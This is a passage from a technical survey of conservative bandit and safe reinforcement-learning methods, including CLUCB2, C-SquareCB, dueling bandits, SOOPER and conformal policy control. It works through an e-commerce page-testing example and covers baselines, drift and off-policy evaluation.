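Suppose Zonlex has a checkpoint after 1,000 visitors, page A has a click rate of 0.5, and α = 0.1, so the floor is 0.45 clicks per visitor. If the first N visitors see an untested page and nobody clicks, the shortfall is 0.45N. Showing page A to everyone else would make up 0.05 × (1,000 − N), so N can be as high as 100. A rule that applies in every round permits the same number of failed trials but spreads them over all 1,000 visitors. With a checkpoint, the algorithm can gather the data from the first 100 visitors and use it for the other 900, but the total may be far below the floor before the checkpoint.

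If T is large enough, the regret bound with the constraint is the same as that of ordinary LinUCB. The required T grows like d² / (αμ₀)², so the checkpoint must be very late when a problem has many features or a strict tolerance.

Garcelon and colleagues first tested CLUCB2 without checkpoints. They generated 70 problems with ten separate arms, ran each 40 times, and reported the problem where their method helped least. Even on that problem, their method had less than half of Conservative UCB's regret after a million rounds. Counting actual rewards reduced regret by 43% on its own, while choosing better among safe arms reduced it by 12%. In a linear problem with 30 actions and 100 features, choosing better among safe actions accounted for nearly all of a 38% reduction in regret.

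They also used the Jester dataset of jokes rated from −10 to 10. The simulated task was to learn a new user's taste from 40 jokes. The preferences came from 19,181 people who had rated all 40, and the baseline was the user's tenth-favourite joke. With α = 0.01, CLUCB2 had less than half the regret of CLUCB. Checkpoints after every 5%, 10% or 12% of the run brought CLUCB2 closer to unconstrained LinUCB. But each run consisted of 100,000 jokes for a single user, so even the most frequent checkpoints were 5,000 jokes apart. The experiment shows that the method works with realistic preferences, but it doesn't show that a real user would stay long enough to benefit.

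The manager's checks don't have to be evenly spaced. If the operator knows the shortest possible interval between them, the algorithm can use that as T. If the intervals are random with a known distribution, the algorithm can use a length that they rarely fall below. But if the manager may check at any moment without warning, the algorithm has to satisfy the constraint in every round.

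## Do the guarantees extend to neural networks, human preferences and continuous control?

The baseline tests described so far compare the floor with a lower bound on what the algorithm has earned. In a small table, the bound comes from counting how often the algorithm has tried each action, and in a linear model it comes from the ellipsoid of plausible weights. A neural network gives a prediction, but usually no interval that provably contains the true value. If Zonlex has only ever shown page A, its network may still predict a click rate of 0.7 for page C. A safety test that treated 0.7 as a lower bound would approve page C without any data on how often users click it.

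Adapting UCB to neural networks does not solve the problem, because the regret bound of NeuralUCB, the best-known attempt, can grow in proportion to T in the worst case, and then it guarantees nothing. Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee (2025) cite earlier work on this limitation in *Conservative Contextual Bandits*, and therefore look for a safety test that works without confidence intervals.

### A safety test from prediction errors

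Deb and colleagues work with costs instead of rewards. A missed sale costs 1 and a sale costs 0, and total expected cost must never exceed (1 + α) times the baseline's. Zonlex's page with a 10% conversion rate has an expected cost of 0.9. With α = 0.1, the limit is 0.99, so the conversion rate could fall to 1%, whereas the same α set a floor of 9% when applied to rewards. To keep that floor, Zonlex would have to set α to about 0.011.

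Their algorithm, C-SquareCB, relies on an online regression method, which predicts the cost of each action, observes the cost of the action played and then updates itself. The method must come with a guarantee that its squared errors are not much larger than those of the best function g in some class:

Σ (prediction − cost)² − min over g of Σ (g − cost)² ≤ Reg(T)

The class must contain the true cost function. In each round, C-SquareCB does the following:

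1. Predict the cost of each of the K actions.
2. Draw a candidate at random. An action whose predicted cost exceeds the lowest one by a gap g has probability 1 / (K + γg), and the action with the lowest predicted cost gets the remaining probability.
3. Play the candidate if it passes the safety test, and update the regression method. Otherwise, play the baseline.

If three pages have predicted losses of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8 and γ is 20, the algorithm picks them with probabilities of 71%, 20% and 9%. This rule, called inverse gap weighting, explores without confidence intervals. γ rises with the number of exploratory rounds, so the algorithm gradually concentrates on the best page.

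The safety test after m exploratory rounds is

(predicted cost of all exploratory rounds and the candidate) + (cost of the baseline rounds) + 16√( m × (Reg + log(4/δ)) ) ≤ (1 + α) × (what the baseline alone would have cost)

The square root allows for prediction errors. Suppose the squared differences between predicted and true expected costs add up to 4 over 400 rounds. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the differences add up to at most √(400 × 4) = 40. With high probability, the regression guarantee limits the sum of squares and therefore the error in the total. The network may still be badly wrong about some visitors, but a cumulative constraint depends only on the total.

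With δ = 0.05 and Reg = 1, the smallest value the theorem permits, the allowance is already 37 after one trial. In the earlier example, each showing of page A adds 0.05 to the budget, so Zonlex would have to show it about 740 times between the first and second trials, compared with nine under Conservative UCB. The published test also has a gap before the first trial. Because m is zero, the allowance is zero too, and the decision depends on an untrained model's prediction. An operator could close this gap by assuming a loss of 1 on the first trial.

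Leaving out constants and terms in δ, the regret is at most of order

√(KT × Reg(T)) + K × Reg(T) / [αc₀(αc₀ + Δ₀)]

where c₀ and Δ₀ are lower limits on the baseline's cost and its suboptimality gap. The second term has the same form as the price that Yang and colleagues derived, but it contains Reg(T), so it can keep growing with T. A variant called C-FastCB replaces T in the first term with the total cost of the best policy, apart from logarithms. If the best policy costs 0.01 per round, that total is 100 after 10,000 rounds, and the first term shrinks by a factor of about ten.

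For the neural version, Deb and colleagues train a very wide network by gradient descent and average the outputs of several randomly perturbed copies. Reg(T) then grows only like log T. However, the proof requires a matrix computed from the network's gradients at each input to be positive definite. It is not positive definite if the same input occurs twice, for example when Zonlex shows one page to two visitors with identical recorded features.

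The experiments turn six public classification datasets into bandit problems. The algorithm picks a class for each example and receives a loss of 0.01 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong. Over 5,000 rounds, both neural algorithms satisfied the constraint and had lower regret than CLUCB, the linear algorithm of Kazerouni and colleagues. These results don't test the theorem directly, because the networks had only 100 units per layer, no perturbed copies and a hand-tuned exploration parameter. The constraint was also weak, because the baseline picked the same class every time. If there are ten equally common classes, its average loss is 0.901 per round, the same as random guessing.

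### Learning from comparisons

Some systems cannot observe a usable reward at all. People give inconsistent scores when they rate a search result or a piece of text, but they find it easier to choose between two. In a dueling bandit, the algorithm shows two items in each round and observes which one the user prefers. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which every item x has a utility f(x) and

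probability that x beats y = 1 / (1 + e^−(f(x) − f(y)))

CLUCB's test needs a lower bound on the overall level of utility, but comparisons can only be used to estimate differences in utility. For example, an item with utility 1 beats an item with utility 0 in 73% of comparisons, and an item with utility 101 beats one with utility 100 just as often.

The paper gives an example in which this makes CLUCB's regret linear. With α = 0.1, every item's utility is a shared 0.5 plus an amount between 0 and 0.225. The comparisons provide information only about the second part, so the confidence set always includes the possibility that the shared part is zero. The lower bound for any pair is therefore at most 0.225, while the floor is at least 0.45. The algorithm has to run the baseline in at least 45% of rounds, however long it continues, even if the operator tells it the baseline's exact utility. This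 caution is unnecessary, because the baseline is always the worse of the two available items and any choice would be safe.

This result applies only to the original form of CLUCB's test. As the paper notes, an algorithm that knows the baseline's utility could instead bound how much each pair differs from the baseline, so the shared part would cancel.

The paper's own solution is a constraint that uses only differences. An item's score is its probability of beating the best available item, so the best item has a score of 0.5 and all others have less. In every round t, the displayed pairs must satisfy

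Σ (score of the better item in the pair) ≥ (1 − α) × Σ (score of the baseline item)

The constraint depends only on the better item in each pair, so a pair with scores of 0.40 and 0.01 counts as much as a pair with two scores of 0.40. This may be acceptable for search results, where the user can ignore a bad option, but it offers little protection to someone who has to try both, such as a patient comparing two settings of a powered leg brace.

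For linear utilities, the MaxInP-BC algorithm keeps a list of items that could still be the best and proposes the pair of them whose difference is most uncertain. It also computes c, the most by which either item's utility could fall short of the best item's. The better item's score is then at least 0.5 − c/4, so the algorithm can check the pair against its budget.

Suppose the baseline's score is 0.40 and α = 0.05, so the floor is 0.38. A pair with c = 0.4 has a guaranteed score of 0.40 and adds 0.02 to the budget. A pair with c = 0.8 has a guaranteed score of 0.30 and uses up 0.08.

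If the budget is too small, the algorithm has to show the baseline. Any pair that contains the baseline satisfies the constraint for that round, but comparing the baseline with itself would give a random result that teaches the algorithm nothing. MaxInP-BC therefore pairs the baseline with the promising item whose comparison with it is most informative. The uncertainty of this comparison is at least half that of the rejected pair, so the algorithm keeps learning while it builds up its budget. In the example, each fallback adds 0.02 to the budget, and four of them add enough to show a pair with c = 0.8.

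With probability at least 1 − δ, the constraint holds in every round, and regret is at most of order

d√T / κ + Δ₀d² / (κ²α²s²)

Here Δ₀ is the largest utility gap between the baseline and the best item, s is the baseline's lowest possible score, and κ is the smallest slope of the Bradley–Terry curve over the possible range of utility differences. The second term does not grow with T, but it grows quickly as κ shrinks. When one item nearly always beats another, the curve is nearly flat, so comparing them gives little information about the size of the difference. If the largest possible difference rises from 2 to 5, the second term becomes about 250 times as large. The operator needs only upper and lower limits on the baseline's score, not its exact value.

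The paper also covers general utility functions, with an algorithm called BTIGW-BC. C-SquareCB's test would not work here, because a model can predict comparisons perfectly and still be wrong about how good the displayed items are. In the paper's example, two models correctly predict that a displayed pair is evenly matched, but one scores the pair at 0.40, above the floor of 0.30, and the other at 0.25, below it. If the algorithm keeps showing that pair, it can never learn from the data which model is right.

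BTIGW-BC avoids the problem by using the regression guarantee to limit its total regret, which limits how far its scores can fall short of 0.5. It draws both items by inverse gap weighting, except in a fallback round, when one item is the baseline and it draws only the other this way.

In the experiments, each algorithm ran for 10,000 rounds on 50 simulated problems. The safety ratio is the total score of the better items divided by the baseline's total.

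| | Linear utilities, α = 0.05 | General utilities, α = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest ratio allowed | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Lowest ratio, unconstrained algorithm | 0.839 | 0.862 |
| Rounds it spent below the limit | about 100 | about 190 |
| Lowest ratio, conservative algorithm | 0.991 | 1.014 |
| Regret of always choosing the baseline, relative to the conservative algorithm | 3.5 times | 2.47 times |

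The unconstrained algorithms thus broke the constraint only briefly, at the start. The ratios are averages over the 50 runs, so they can hide a dip in a single run. The safety theorem doesn't cover the tested versions. MaxInP-BC used a confidence radius that was tuned on separate simulations and was only 5% as wide as the theory requires. The general utility functions were 64 random quadratics, so the experiment did not involve neural networks or real users.

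### Handing over control of a robot

SOOPER, the method of Wendl and colleagues that can switch to a trusted policy before any action, is designed for continuous states such as the position and speed of a robot. Its safety test needs an upper limit on the cost of handing over. In principle, this is the trusted policy's highest expected cost in any plausible model of the robot, but there are too many models to search. SOOPER instead simulates the trusted policy in its best-guess model and adds a penalty at every step:

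cost of the step + λ × (the model's uncertainty about the next state)

With a large enough λ, the result is provably an upper limit. The theorem can require a very large λ. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99, the state has four variables, no step costs more than 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. Even if the confidence intervals extend only one unit of model uncertainty on each side, λ is 2,970. An uncertainty of 0.001 then adds about 3 to a step's cost, three times the true maximum.

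While the switching rule is pessimistic, SOOPER plans its exploration optimistically. In its simulator, it adds a reward bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain. The resulting data help it find better policies and also lower the penalty, which lets it prove more policies safe.

Many earlier methods did these jobs one after the other. They explored without regard to reward until the set of provably safe policies was large enough, and only then looked for a good policy. Such methods can promise a good final policy, but the robot may perform arbitrarily badly during the first phase. Because SOOPER pursues reward from the beginning, Wendl and colleagues can bound its total regret over N episodes by a constant times

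Γ^(7/2) × √N

Γ is the maximum information gain, which measures how much there is to learn about the robot's dynamics. It grows with N, and it grows faster when the dynamics are more irregular. Ignoring logarithms, the bound is sublinear only if Γ grows more slowly than N^(1/7).

Besides a safe trusted policy, the safety guarantee needs strong assumptions about the dynamics and the model:

- The true dynamics belong to a known family of smooth functions, and the operator has a valid limit on their complexity.
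- Random disturbances are independent and follow a normal distribution.
- The model is calibrated, which means that its intervals contain the true dynamics everywhere with high probability.

Calibration is hard to establish for a neural network. The practical version of SOOPER trains several networks and uses their disagreement to measure uncertainty. Wendl and colleagues found this reliable in their experiments, but networks trained on the same data can all make the same mistake, and their disagreement then understates the uncertainty.

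Most of the experiments imitate a common situation in robotics, where engineers train a policy in a simulator that doesn't quite match the real machine. On five simulated tasks with such a mismatch, SOOPER stayed within the cost limit throughout learning. By the end, it performed at least as well as every competing method that also stayed within the limit. It also stayed within the limit when it started from a policy trained on two million recorded steps, and when it had to balance a pole using only 64 × 64 pixel images.

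Wendl and colleagues then trained a small remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them. The car makes 60 decisions per second, and both its controls and its position measurements are delayed. Over five repetitions, SOOPER roughly doubled the initial policy's reward and stayed within the cost limit. This is good evidence that the approach can work on physical hardware, but five repetitions are too few to show that violations are rare.

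### Limiting the departure from a safe policy

A network's predictions of reward or of the next state may be wrong, but a computer can often calculate exactly how likely the network is to choose each action. A language model, for instance, assigns a probability to every answer it could write. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) bases its safety guarantee on these probabilities. The method starts with a safe policy, records of what happened under it, and an optimised but untested new policy. The operator chooses the highest average loss to tolerate, such as a maximum share of harmful answers.

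The method mixes the two policies by limiting how much more often the new one may choose an action:

new probability of an action ∝ min( probability under the new policy, β × probability under the safe policy )

A very small β gives the safe policy and a very large one gives the new policy. The choice of β relies on the safe policy's records, which importance sampling can reweight to estimate the loss at any β. Some policies look safe only because their estimated loss is too low by chance, so picking the largest β that looks safe would be a mistake.

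Suppose a medical chatbot can give a brief answer or a detailed one. The safe policy gives detailed answers 10% of the time, and the new policy would give them 80% of the time. In 200 records from the safe policy, 6 of the 20 detailed answers were harmful and none of the 180 brief ones were. The tolerance is 10%.

To allow for the uncertainty, the method adds an imaginary harmful record to the 200 and gives it the largest weight that any answer could have. If w is the weight of a detailed answer, the adjusted risk estimate is (6w + w) / (200 + w).

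| β | Share of detailed answers | w | Adjusted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 10% | 1.0 | 3.5% |
| 0.50 | 20% | 2.0 | 6.9% |
| 0.81 | 29% | 2.9 | 9.9% |
| 1.00 | 33% | 3.3 | 11.5% |
| 8.00 | 80% | 8.0 | 26.9% |

The method raises β from its lowest value and stops at 0.81, just before the adjusted risk exceeds the tolerance. The chatbot can then give detailed answers almost three times as often from the first day. To produce an answer, it draws one from the new policy. It always keeps a brief answer, but it keeps a detailed one with a probability of 0.81 / 8, or about 10%, and otherwise draws again. Each answer takes between three and four draws on average, so the protection requires extra computing time.

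Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected loss is at most

tolerance + max(tolerance, B − tolerance) × ε

where B is the largest possible loss and ε measures how much β could change, in relative terms, if one record were different. With a tolerance of 10%, B = 1 and ε = 0.02, the limit is 11.8%. In small datasets, ε can be much larger. If one more of the chatbot's 20 detailed answers had been harmful, β would have been 0.67 instead of 0.81. The theorem also requires exact weights, which are too expensive to compute after several rounds of updates, so the practical version approximates them.

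The guarantee assumes the mix of questions stays the same. It also holds only on average, over all questions and over the records the operator might have collected, so it does not cover a particular patient's question.

The method's main test simulated biomolecular design. A small language model proposed sequences of 32 symbols, some of which were infeasible, like a protein that a cell cannot produce. Without protection, the share of infeasible proposals soon rose above 80%. With it, the share stayed close to the chosen tolerance. Tolerances above 60% gave slightly better designs than no protection, probably because the model wasted fewer trials on infeasible sequences. A 60% failure rate may be acceptable in a laboratory simulation, but it would not be for medical advice.

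Prinster and colleagues also tested a related method on medical questions, without exploration. GPT-3.5 Turbo had already written the answers, and the method set how confident a system had to be in a claim to keep it. The share of false claims stayed at or below the target, whichever level was set, and the answers kept at least as many true claims as with the competing methods, often many more.

A policy can meet a limit on average loss and still harm individuals. Jin and Egami (2026), in *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, give the example of a treatment that helps 60% of people and harms the other 40% by the same amount. It improves the average outcome, so an ordinary policy would recommend it to everyone. Their method uses data from a completed randomised experiment to choose whom to treat. It limits the probability that a person receives the treatment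 and does worse than without it, and it doesn't need an accurate model of outcomes. The limit applies to the whole population, so if it is 5% and the rule treats one person in ten, up to half of those treated could be harmed.

### What each method assumes and certifies

| Method | What the operator must supply | What the method certifies |
|---|---|---|
| C-SquareCB | The baseline's expected costs; a regression method with a proven error limit; a class of functions that contains the true one | The running total of expected cost |
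| MaxInP-BC and BTIGW-BC | A baseline item and a limit on its utility gap; preferences that follow the Bradley–Terry model | The running total of the better item's score |
| SOOPER | A trusted policy that is safe in every plausible model; a calibrated model of the dynamics | The expected cost of each episode |
| Conformal policy control | Records from a safe policy; the action probabilities of both policies; a stable mix of situations | The average loss of the next action, plus a term that depends on the data |

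Of these methods, conformal policy control depends least on the quality of the neural network. A poorly trained network may propose useless actions, but calibration still limits how often the system takes them. With the other methods, a network that violates the assumptions can also make the safety test wrong.

Conformal policy control can also protect reward if the operator counts missing reward as loss. Suppose page A has a click rate of 0.5 and Zonlex wants at least 0.45. Zonlex can count each missed click as a loss of 1 and set the tolerance to 0.55. The method would then keep the expected click rate for each new visitor to at least 0.45 minus the ε term. This per-visitor guarantee is stricter than the cumulative baseline constraint.

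## What must be known in advance, and what if it is wrong?

The safety proofs for Conservative UCB and its successors rest on several assumptions:

- The operator knows the baseline's expected reward, usually from long experience.
- The reward model, such as a weighted sum of features, is correct.
- The operator knows how noisy the rewards are.
- Each reward arrives before the next decision.
- Average rewards do not change over time.

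Recent work still relies on most of these assumptions. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits*, for example, gives the learner the baseline's reward and assumes that the weights in the reward model are fixed.

For clicks, the noise scale has a known upper limit because each reward is between 0 and 1. But the linear algorithm CLUCB, from Kazerouni and colleagues, takes the noise scale as an input, and the operator has to estimate it when the reward is revenue per visitor. If normally distributed noise has twice the assumed standard deviation, a nominal 95% interval contains the true average only about 67% of the time.

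### A baseline whose reward is unknown

If the operator doesn't know the baseline's reward μ₀, it is missing from both sides of the budget test: what the baseline rounds earned, and what the baseline would have earned in all rounds. Wu and colleagues combine the two terms. Let L_i and U_i be the lower and upper bounds for arm i, N_i the number of times the algorithm has played it, and J the arm that UCB proposes in round t. The provable budget becomes

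ξ′ = Σ L_i N_i + L_J + [N₀ − (1 − α)t] × U₀

where the sum covers only the alternatives. *Conservative Contextual Combinatorial Cascading Bandit* (2021) gives a short proof for the same kind of test, with two cases:

- If N₀ is below (1 − α)t, the bracket is negative. A higher value for the baseline then lowers the budget, so the upper bound U₀ is the cautious choice.
- If N₀ is at least (1 − α)t, the baseline rounds alone satisfy the constraint, whatever the baseline earns.

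Overestimating the baseline therefore only slows learning, while underestimating it can break the constraint.

Suppose page A (0.5 clicks per visitor) is the baseline and page B (0.6) is the only alternative, with α = 0.1 and observed averages equal to the true rates. If Zonlex has no records of page A, the first trial of B still comes in round 10, because the bracket is exactly zero after nine showings of A. The missing records slow the algorithm later, when B's lower bound has to compensate for A's upper bound instead of A's true rate. With the simple confidence radius, the algorithm needs about 1,000 showings of A before it can show B to everyone, compared with 289 when A's rate is known. Records of 10,000 earlier visitors to page A would reduce this to about 400.

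The regret keeps the same order because the baseline is now just one more arm to learn about. If the algorithm plays it only about L/Δ₀² times, where Δ₀ is its suboptimality gap and L the usual logarithmic factor, those rounds cost no more than trials of any other arm with that gap. If it plays the baseline more often, it has enough data to bring U₀ within Δ₀/2 of μ₀. The best arm then still earns more than the floor that the algorithm defends, so playing it adds to the budget and the fallbacks eventually stop. (Wu and colleagues' proof reaches this second case after 4L/Δ₀² baseline rounds, but it overlooks that an upper bound can exceed the true value by two confidence radii. The number should be 16L/Δ₀², which changes only the constants.)

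Kazerouni and colleagues use a similar test for linear models. It compares the least the algorithm has plausibly earned with the most the baseline would plausibly have earned. The regret grows at the same rate as before, but the denominator of the added penalty changes from αr(αr + Δ₀) to (αr)², where r is the baseline's lowest expected reward. For r = 0.5 and Δ₀ = 0.1, this makes the penalty three times as large at α = 0.1 and 21 times as large at α = 0.01.

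In a combinatorial bandit, the algorithm chooses several items at once, such as the products on a page, and observes a reward for each. *Contextual Combinatorial Conservative Bandits* (Zhang, Li and Liu, 2019) allows the value of a set to be any function of its items' rewards that never falls when a reward rises and changes only by a limited amount when rewards change slightly. Upper bounds on the items' rewards then give an upper bound on the set's value, and Wu and colleagues' test works with sets in place of arms. The regret bound has the same order whether or not the baseline's reward is known, unless a set can contain more than about d³ items, where d is the number of features. In a simulation with 100 items and sets of at most two, the version given the baseline's reward had lower regret.

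### A baseline known only from old records

Some organisations can't give the algorithm a baseline policy. A hospital, for example, may have years of patient records but no written rule that reproduces its doctors' decisions. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* shows how the StepMix algorithm can start from such records. StepMix keeps the expected reward of every episode above a floor γ.

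The first step extracts a policy with an offline algorithm called VI-LCB. For each action in each state, VI-LCB computes a lower value in the same way as for a policy certificate, subtracting a penalty that shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the number of records of that action in that state. It then picks the action with the highest lower value. It seldom picks a drug that the doctors rarely prescribed in that situation, because the penalty for that drug is too large.

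Let V be the value of the old policy. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the hospital needs

H⁵SA / (V − γ)²

recorded episodes, for S states, A actions and H steps. With high probability, the extracted policy is then worth at least (V + γ)/2, so it keeps at least half of the old policy's safety margin. StepMix uses it as the baseline.

For an eight-week treatment with 10 patient states and three drugs, suppose the old policy is worth 4 points and the floor is 3.6. The formula then requires about 6 million patient records. If the old policy were worth 4.4 points, its margin above the floor would double and 1.5 million records would be enough. The old policy's quality also affects the regret, because the main part of the constraint's penalty is proportional to the baseline's suboptimality gap divided by the square of its margin. The theorem has to allow for the loss of half the margin.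 If the best policy is worth 6 points and the old one 4, that part of the penalty becomes 4.4 times as large as it would be if StepMix could use the old policy directly.

The old policy must perform above the floor. The hospital can check this by averaging the total rewards in its records, but only if patients still respond to treatment as they did when the records were made.

In the earlier simulation with five states, StepMix and EpsMix did about as well with an extracted baseline as with a given one. They learned faster from 8,000 recorded episodes than from 5,000, but the larger dataset also came from a better policy, so the experiment doesn't show how much the extra data helped. Both datasets were smaller than the theorem requires. Its formula gives at least 9,500 episodes here, even with the constants left out.

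### When the recorded baseline is out of date

Suppose Zonlex's records list page A at 0.50 clicks per visitor, but demand has risen and the page now gets 0.60. With α = 0.1, the manager expects at least 0.54. The algorithm guarantees only 0.45, which is 75% of what page A would get today.

Suppose the only alternative is page G, with a current click rate of 0.52. Conservative UCB uses 0.50 as both the upper and lower bound for page A, so G looks better. After showing A about 800 times, the algorithm shows G to everyone. The table gives expected clicks after 10,000 visitors.

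| | With the recorded rate | With the current rate |
|---|---|---|
| 800 showings of page A | 400 | 480 |
| 9,200 showings of page G | 4,784 | 4,784 |
| Total | 5,184 | 5,264 |
| Floor | 4,500 | 5,400 |

The algorithm calculates a surplus of 684 clicks, but the actual total has been below the manager's floor since about the 3,200th visitor. The shortfall grows by two clicks with every 100 visitors. The additional clicks on page A are in the log, but the budget test never uses them because it treats A's rate as known.

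If the recorded rate is too low by e and the intervals for the alternatives hold, the total can fall short of the true floor by at most

e × [(1 − α)t − N₀]

At first, when the algorithm shows page A to nine visitors in ten, the bracket is zero and the error does no harm. The error becomes dangerous once the algorithm relies mainly on alternatives. At that stage, it also collects little or no new data on the baseline.

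Estimating the baseline's reward doesn't solve the problem if the estimate pools old and new data. If 10,000 old visitors average 0.50 and 800 new ones average 0.60, the pooled average is 0.507 and its upper bound is about 0.55, well below the current rate of 0.60.

### Rewards that drift

Zhang and colleagues left changing baselines to future work. Later papers allow some kinds of change, usually with a weaker guarantee.

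*Bandits for Efficient Experimentation* (Das, Radji and colleagues, 2026) considers farmers who test treatments over several seasons. Every recommendation should meet a floor, which is a set fraction of what the baseline would earn for that farmer. The paper's algorithm, Dri-MED, lets changing conditions affect the noise but not a treatment's average effect, so the theorem would not cover page A's rise from 0.50 to 0.60. The assumption is plausible if each site also has a control plot and the reward is the difference between the two plots, because a dry season affects both. The expected number of recommendations below the floor is of order d, ignoring logarithmic factors, where d is again the number of features. This bound does not limit how far below the floor each of those recommendations falls.

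Stradi, Kalupahana and colleagues (2026), in *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs*, let the averages themselves change, in bandits with limits on separate costs. They cite a proof by Mannor and colleagues (2009) that if the constraints can change arbitrarily, no algorithm can keep both regret and total violation sublinear. Their own bounds therefore depend on C, which adds up how far the average costs are from the best-fitting fixed values in each round. If the algorithm observes only the costs of the actions it takes, the bounds are of order

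√T + C for the total violation, and √T + C√T for the regret

Suppose one action's average cost shifts by 0.1 for the last 100 of 10,000 rounds. Then C is 10, and the formulas give 110 and 1,100. If the shift lasts 5,000 rounds, C is 500 and the formulas give 600 and 50,100. The figure of 50,100 is worthless, since nobody can lose more than 10,000 in 10,000 rounds.

For larger changes, Stradi and colleagues describe earlier algorithms that keep the violation sublinear but compete only with a fraction ρ/(1+ρ) of the best reward, where ρ is the margin by which some strategy satisfies the constraints in every round. With a margin of 0.1, the fraction is about 9%.

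DUET, the algorithm in *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm*, comes closest to solving the problem of Zonlex's outdated record. Its benchmark is what the baseline would have earned in the same rounds, so the benchmark rises when demand raises the baseline's reward. DUET doesn't need a recorded baseline reward. It estimates what the baseline would have lost in rounds when the learner chose the action by reweighting the observed losses, as in importance sampling.

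Like the algorithm of Müller and colleagues, DUET mixes the baseline with a learning algorithm and doubles the learner's share when the baseline has done much worse than the best fixed action. If the learner does too badly, DUET restarts it with a smaller share and a larger allowance for losses. DUET's expected loss relative to the baseline grows only like log T, even if rewards change arbitrarily.

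The baseline must play every arm with some probability. Otherwise, keeping the loss logarithmic can force regret of order T/log T relative to the best action. The guarantee also holds only on average over runs.

None of these results covers the case where the baseline always plays one arm, that arm's reward can change without limit, and the constraint must hold in every round with high probability. Zonlex could still meet the constraint by assuming that every visitor shown another page would have clicked on page A. But if A earns 0.5 clicks per visitor and B earns 0.6, Zonlex could then never show B to more than about one visitor in seven.

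Under drift, regret is easier to control than the constraint is. *On the Peril of (Even a Little) Nonstationarity in Satisficing Regret Minimization* (2026) describes existing methods that use only recent data or try to detect sudden changes. If the arms' average rewards change only between M stretches of rounds, these methods have regret of order √(MT) relative to the best arm in each round. With four stretches and 10,000 rounds, √(MT) is 200, compared with 100 for a single stretch. Using only recent data would also keep the estimate of the baseline current, but only if the algorithm keeps playing the baseline.

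### Wrong models and late rewards

Suppose a page earns 0.5 clicks per visitor with one image, 0.6 with two and 0.2 with four. A linear model fitted only to data from pages with one or two images predicts 0.8 for four. As more people visit those pages, the confidence interval around 0.8 narrows, so CLUCB will eventually classify the four-image page as safe without having shown it to anyone.

An algorithm can sometimes learn to act well even when its model is wrong. *Bad Values but Good Behavior* (2023) identifies a set of problems in which epsilon-greedy and LinUCB have regret of order √T however large the model's error is. A learner can choose well if it knows only which action is best, but a baseline test also requires accurate values. If a model predicts 0.7 and 0.6 for pages that actually earn 0.4 and 0.3, it ranks them correctly, but the test may approve both even though they are below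 a floor of 0.45.

An operator can keep the reward model out of the safety test by counting the rewards already received, as Garcelon and colleagues do, and assuming the next trial earns nothing. A wrong model then wastes trials but doesn't break the constraint. The test still needs the baseline's reward and an allowance for luck.

Late rewards slow learning but don't have to make the test unsafe. Wu and colleagues' proof requires only valid lower bounds, so while a trial's result is pending, the algorithm can value the trial at the arm's current lower bound, which may be zero. Deciding when a result is complete is harder. Suppose Zonlex gives visitors a week to buy, and 10 out of 100 buy on the first day. If the system records sales immediately but non-sales only after a week, on the second day it has ten sales and no non-sales, and the conversion rate appears to be 100%.

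Counting the other 90 visitors as non-buyers from the start has the opposite effect. This is cautious for a new page, but it sets the floor too low when the baseline's reward is unknown. Zonlex can avoid both errors by using only visitors whose week is over. When rewards change and the baseline is randomised, Hu and colleagues' Prudent-Banker has a proven guarantee that allows for delays.

### Which errors the data can reveal

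Zonlex could have detected the rise in page A's click rate with a simple test:

1. Show the baseline to a small random share of visitors at all times, even after the algorithm has stopped falling back on it.
2. Each week, compute the click rate p of the m visitors in this group.
3. Raise an alarm if p exceeds μ₀ + z√(μ₀(1 − μ₀)/m), where μ₀ is the recorded rate.
4. After an alarm, replace μ₀ with an upper confidence bound from recent visitors only, and recalculate the budget.

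With z = 3.1, a year of weekly tests has about a 5% chance of producing any false alarm. If 385 visitors a week see page A, the alarm threshold is 0.579. A rise to 0.60 then has an 80% chance of triggering an alarm in the first week and a 96% chance within two weeks. If these 385 visitors are 5% of the total, Zonlex needs about 7,700 visitors a week. The group has to be random because fallback rounds occur mostly early in the run and may not represent later visitors.

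If page B earns 0.6 and page A still earns 0.5, the group loses about 38 clicks to the test every week it runs, so regret grows linearly.

A similar check can reveal a wrong reward model or a drifting alternative. Suppose the model predicted 240 clicks from the last 400 visitors and Zonlex received 200. The standard deviation of the total is at most 10 clicks, so a shortfall of 40 is very unlikely to be due to chance. For rewards such as revenue, the operator can also compare the spread of recent results with the assumed noise scale.

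No check on past results can show how an untested page, such as the four-image page, would perform. If the baseline never serves some group of visitors, the data also can't show what it would earn from them. A log of clicks can't show whether clicks reflect what visitors want.

Monitoring also can't detect a change until it has affected some visitors. If page A's rate jumps from 0.50 to 0.60 just after a weekly test, the algorithm keeps using the old floor for at least another week. Over 7,700 visitors, that floor is 693 clicks too low.

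## How are new policies checked and released in live systems?

An operator can use records of what happened under the old policy to screen out some bad policies before any users are exposed to them. The operator can then release a policy that passes to a small share of users, and withdraw it if the results are poor.

### Estimating a policy's reward from old records

Off-policy evaluation estimates how a new policy would perform from data that another policy collected. Suppose Zonlex shows page A to a random 80% of visitors and page B to the other 20%. A new policy would show A to 40% and B to 60%. Here are the records of four visitors:

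| Visitor | Page | Click | Probability under the old policy | Probability under the new policy | Weight | Weight × click |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | A | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | A | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | B | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 3 | 3 |

The new policy would show page B three times as often as the old one, so each visit to B counts three times. The estimated click rate is the average of the last column, 3.5 / 4 = 0.875. *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (2020) uses this method, called importance sampling, for single decisions, and COPTIMIST uses it for whole episodes.

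The estimate is right on average if the logged probabilities are correct and the old policy has some chance of showing any page that the new one would show. But a few records can dominate it. If visitor 4 had not clicked, the estimate would be 0.125. If all four had clicked, it would be 1.125, which is impossible for a click rate.

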